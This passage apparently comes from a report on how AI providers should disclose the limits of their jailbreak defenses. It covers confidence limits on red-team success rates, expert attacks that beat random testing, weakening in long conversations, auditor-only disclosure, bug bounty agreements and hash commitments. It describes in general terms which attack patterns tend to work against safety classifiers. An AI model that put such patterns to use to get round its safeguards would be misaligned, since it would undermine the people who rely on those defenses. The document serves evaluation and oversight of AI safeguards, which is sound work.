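Every entry in the vague column could be an honest summary, but a reader could do almost nothing with it. A company whose chatbot reads web pages can see from the exact column that the tests provide no evidence about attacks hidden in those pages. A service whose users hold 40-turn conversations can see that it should expect a failure rate over 20 times the headline figure.

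The confidence limits come from the methods described earlier. Twelve successes in 3,000 random draws give an upper limit of about 0.65%. If the judge misses one success in ten, the limit rises to 0.72%, which the makers round up to 0.8%. Nine of the 12 successes came from the 375 draws in one family, a success rate of 2.4%. The upper limit for that family is 5.9% after allowing for chance, for picking out the worst of eight families and for the judge's misses.

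These limits assume that attackers choose at random within each family. The experts did not choose at random, and their best attack worked on 27.5% of the questions, so a provider that published only the 5.9% figure would mislead readers about what a skilled person can do. The statement puts no limit on the success rate of the most effective single attack, because that would require a certificate, and no known certificate covers a set of attacks this varied.

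The row for harmless requests needs more than one figure, since most traffic has nothing to do with chemistry. Even with a refusal rate of 0.06% across all users, the rate could be much higher for the students and chemists who need the model most.

The expiry condition is there because the results of a jailbreak search go out of date, as they did within a week in Anthropic's public demo. If someone finds a universal jailbreak, users should hear about it before the six months are up.

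None of this requires unusual resources. The random test needs at most 150,000 responses from the model, fewer than the roughly 240,000 tests in the first stage of the FAR.AI study by Timm and colleagues. Listing the exclusions takes no extra resources, but a provider may find it embarrassing.

### Would an exact statement help attackers?

One objection is that the statement shows attackers which attacks to try. An attacker who reads the exact column learns that long conversations work better than short ones and that nobody tested images. Anthropic withheld some details of its classifiers for this reason.

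The objection is strongest for specific, current weaknesses that the provider can't fix quickly, and weaker for the defense's general boundaries. Attackers can find out whether a chatbot accepts images by sending one. They can also learn which requests the guards stop by trying them, since Fable 5 notifies users when it blocks a request. Customers and governments are less likely to run such tests, so secrecy about the boundaries mostly keeps information from the people who rely on the defense. Anthropic evidently saw little danger in listing the harms that its cybersecurity guards don't cover. In its first contest, which tested the prototype, it even described the system's architecture to the attackers.

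A provider can split the statement into a public part and a private part for auditors. The public part would contain the goals, channels, success rule, type of evidence, overall limits, broad exclusions and expiry date. Auditors would also receive the test questions, the catalog of techniques, the failure rate for each family and the prompts that worked. Developers could also train on the test questions if they were public, which is why Gray Swan withholds its own.

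In the invented example, the provider might state in the public part that protection weakens in conversations of more than ten turns and that the auditor has the figures. This gives attackers a hint, but it also warns customers to cap the length of conversations. If the provider can enforce that cap itself, it can remove the weakness instead of hiding it.

Confidential disclosure works only if the auditor is free to report something useful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bug bounty programs for chemical and biological jailbreaks require participants to sign agreements that forbid them from disclosing their findings without permission. Anthropic's agreement applies even to jailbreaks it has fixed. They propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs secret but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period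 has passed. They would also let researchers notify governments and other affected developers. Anthropic already runs a more open channel for Fable 5's cyber jailbreaks, which anyone can use without signing such an agreement.

The same rules would suit auditors. An auditor could publicly confirm that the declared attack set matched the tests, that its own attacks gave similar rates, and that it knew of no undisclosed breach as of a given date. Anthropic has promised to give US government partners early access to new models and their safeguards for this kind of testing. The public would learn more if those partners published the attack set they used and the rate they measured, rather than just calling the safeguards "robust".

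Researchers outside these arrangements also need somewhere to send what they find. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a center that would pass each report to every affected developer. If the form had a field for whether the attack fell inside the declared set, each report would either be evidence against the provider's claim or add to the known exclusions.

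A provider could still change a confidential set of covered attacks after a breach and claim that the attack was never covered. It can prevent this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the full statement on the day of release. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and in practice any change to the document changes the string. The hash reveals nothing useful to attackers, but an auditor could later use it to prove that the declared set was the one in force at release.
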